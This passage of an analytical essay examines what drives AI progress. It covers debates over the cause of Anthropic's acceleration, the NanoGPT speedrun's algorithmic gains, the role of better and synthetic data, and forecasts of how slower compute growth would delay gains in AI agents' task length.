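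The cause of Anthropic's acceleration is also disputed. METR attributed most of it to AI systems helping with research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that it may instead have come from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later than OpenAI. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to help much, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused the second acceleration, one might expect OpenAI to have sped up again around then, but nostalgebraist sees no sign that the industry's frontier accelerated twice.

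Nostalgebraist's explanation is a serious alternative because it attributes both accelerations to one method. However, it relies on sparse capability scores, and METR's staff had access to internal evidence that outsiders have not seen. If nostalgebraist is right, the same method doubled the pace of progress at two companies, but at one more than a year later than at the other, while both were rapidly buying chips. That gap would be hard to explain if compute alone set the pace.

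### A race to train the same small model

The NanoGPT speedrun fixes the hardware at one machine with eight H100s. Keller Jordan, a machine-learning researcher, started it in 2024 from a program by Andrej Karpathy that reproduces the smallest version of GPT-2. Contestants compete to reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text as quickly as possible. They may change the network, the training method and the code, but not the training text.

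Karpathy's program took 45 minutes. By mid-January 2025, less than eight months later, the record was just under three minutes, a 15-fold speedup. The five steps below account for a fivefold speedup, or about 60 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

| Date | Main changes | Record before and after (minutes) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | rotary position encoding, better learning rate | 45 to 31.4 | 1.43-fold |
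| October 2024 | Muon, a new way to calculate each training step | 31.4 to 24.9 | 1.26-fold |
| October 2024 | new activation function, rescaling inside attention | 22.3 to 15.2 | 1.47-fold |
| November 2024 | extra shortcuts between layers, a cap on output scores | 10.8 to 8.2 | 1.32-fold |
| November 2024 | attention over longer passages, with faster code | 7.2 to 5.0 | 1.43-fold |

Neither faster chips nor larger training runs can have caused these gains, because every record uses the same chips and the runs became shorter. The contest shows that a great deal of algorithmic progress is possible without growth in hardware or training compute.

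But contestants could take ideas from anywhere. Every step in the table except Muon uses something developed elsewhere. Google researchers found the activation function in 2021 with an automated search over many designs, and Google had already used the cap on output scores in its Gemma 2 models. Meta's PyTorch team wrote the tool behind the faster attention code. The contestants also started from a 2019 design, so they could catch up on five years of published work in a few months. Progress then slowed, and the record took the rest of 2025 to fall from three minutes to about two.

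The contest also doesn't limit the number of experiments. At $2 an hour for each chip, a trial cost $12 when the record was 45 minutes and about 80 cents when it was three minutes, so each improvement let contestants run more trials for the same money. In a small contest, better algorithms can thus increase the number of experiments even if hardware doesn't get cheaper. This is harder at the frontier, because companies tend to use the savings to train larger models.

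Muon, which contestants found using only a few chips, shows that ideas from small experiments can also be useful in large ones. The Chinese company Moonshot AI reported in February 2025 that Muon roughly halved the compute needed for training compared with the standard method, and later used a version of it to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. But a Stanford group found that the speed-up from Muon and similar methods over a well-tuned standard method fell from 1.4-fold for models with 100 million parameters to 1.1-fold for those with 1.2 billion. The size of a gain in the contest is therefore a poor guide to its size at scale.

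### Better data instead of better algorithms

The researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most of what analysts call algorithmic progress is better data. Anson Ho of Epoch AI finds the argument largely convincing and gives the example of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which appeared almost six years apart. His best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, which would mean a millionfold gain between the two models, but their designs do not look different enough to explain a gain that large.

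The data changed much more. Companies used to train models on raw web pages. Now they filter the text, choose the mix of subjects, and use other models to write large amounts of new text. They also pay people to produce examples. Surge AI, which supplies such data, had over $1 billion in annual revenue by 2025.

Training on another model's output can save a great deal of compute. Ho cites DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the larger BERT and kept 97 per cent of BERT's abilities with 3 per cent of the compute. But several studies that tried to exclude models trained this way still found very fast progress, so he doubts that data explains all of it. The speedrun supports his doubt, because its rules fix the training text and better methods and code still produced a 15-fold gain.

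It is hard to tell statistically how much of the measured algorithmic gain came from better data. In the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted in 2024, better methods have the same effect as more data, so a network that learns twice as much from each page would look the same as one trained on pages that are twice as informative. Cunningham and colleagues cite that work as a reason to think that data will not become a bottleneck, because better methods can stretch a limited supply. That conclusion is weaker if much of the measured gain came from better text, since companies may run out of ways to improve the text.

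If Millidge is right, compute still contributes to progress, because generating synthetic data takes compute. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter of the teacher model, while training on it takes about six per parameter of the student. A teacher three times the size of its student therefore uses about as much compute to generate the text as the student uses to learn from it.

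In a hypothetical example, a model with 10 billion parameters needs 5 trillion tokens of web text to reach a given level of performance, but only 1 trillion tokens if a model with 100 billion parameters wrote the text.

| | Web text | Synthetic text for one model | Synthetic text shared by ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | 3 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^22 | 6 × 10^22 |
| Its share of writing the text | 0 | 2 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^22 |
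| Total operations | 3 × 10^23 | 2.6 × 10^23 | 8 × 10^22 |
| Gain over web text | 1 | 1.15 | 3.75 |

Counting only the compute used to train the student gives a fivefold gain in both cases with synthetic text. The true saving depends on how many models share the text and how much of it the company discards as unusable. The fivefold figure also leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. DistilBERT saves training compute only for someone who already has BERT, since training both takes 103 per cent as much compute as training BERT alone.

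Some of the apparent separation between compute and algorithmic progress comes from how compute is counted. A company can keep its training runs the same size and use the extra compute to produce training data. Data that people write or grade depends mainly on money, so it would connect progress to budgets rather than chips.

### What slower compute growth would do

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives longer construction times as a reason to expect compute growth to slow. A laboratory that spends under $30 million can rent chips immediately. Spending $10 billion to $30 billion requires building a very large data centre and perhaps a power plant, which takes two to three years. At around $300 billion, the industry would need a new chip factory, which takes four to five years.

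Whitfill, Snodin and Becker forecast the effect of such a slowdown on the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete, which had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Their model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* comes down to

$$g_{\text{task length}} = \gamma\,(g_{\text{training compute}} + r\,g_{\text{research compute}}),$$

where each g is a growth rate, r is the return to research and γ measures how strongly task length responds to compute and algorithms combined. They estimate γ at 0.454, so a tenfold increase in the combination makes tasks about 2.8 times longer.

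They tested part of this model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families of language models. Within each family, the methods stayed nearly the same while training compute varied. On a logarithmic scale, task length rose almost linearly with compute over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation within families, and 95 per cent after a correction for models that were trained on too little data for their size.

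The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows markedly after about 2028. Agents that succeed half the time at tasks that take a person a month would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Agents that succeed 80 per cent of the time would arrive seven years later than on the old trend. Longer and more demanding milestones are delayed more, because more of the remaining progress has to happen after the slowdown. If the slight flattening at the top of the Llama and Qwen results is real, the delays would be longer still. For week-long tasks at 50 per cent reliability, the delay would rise from two years to seven.

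The test on Llama and Qwen supports γ, but it doesn't cover the other half of the model, in which research compute produces better algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that link. They infer the size of the combined effect from steady growth in both compute and task length, and such evidence can't separate causes. Adding human researchers to the model changes the predicted slowdown only slightly. If compute growth halves and hiring continues, growth in task length slows by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

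The same equation shows what should happen if only one kind of compute stops growing. The table uses r = 0.95, the paper's value for its version with researchers, and assumes that both kinds of compute had been growing at the same rate.

| Training compute | Research compute | Doubling time of task length |
|---|---|---|
| keeps growing | keeps growing | 7 months |
| growth halves | growth halves | 14 months |
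| stops growing | keeps growing | 14 months |
| keeps growing | stops growing | 14 months |
| stops growing | stops growing | no further growth |

Anthropic's recent record fits this model badly. If the company's training runs had stopped growing, the model would predict progress at about half the old speed, but METR found that the speed had nearly doubled. For research compute alone to explain that, it would have to grow about four times as fast as before on a logarithmic scale. If research compute had been tripling each year, it would now have to grow about 90-fold each year, while the company's compute spending has been growing about fourfold. The comparison is loose because METR measured a capability index, not task length.

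Either Anthropic's training runs grew substantially while staying below the 10^26 ceiling, or something outside the model sped up its research. The leading candidates for the latter are AI assistance and the late arrival of reinforcement learning. Tadepalli favours a mixture of AI assistance and extra research compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume no automated researchers, and write that their model holds only until AI labour can drive progress without more compute. The delays they predict are therefore best read as what happens if research compute remains the bottleneck. A company with capable automated researchers and a fixed supply of chips could fall well short of the old trend and still reach these milestones years before the model predicts.
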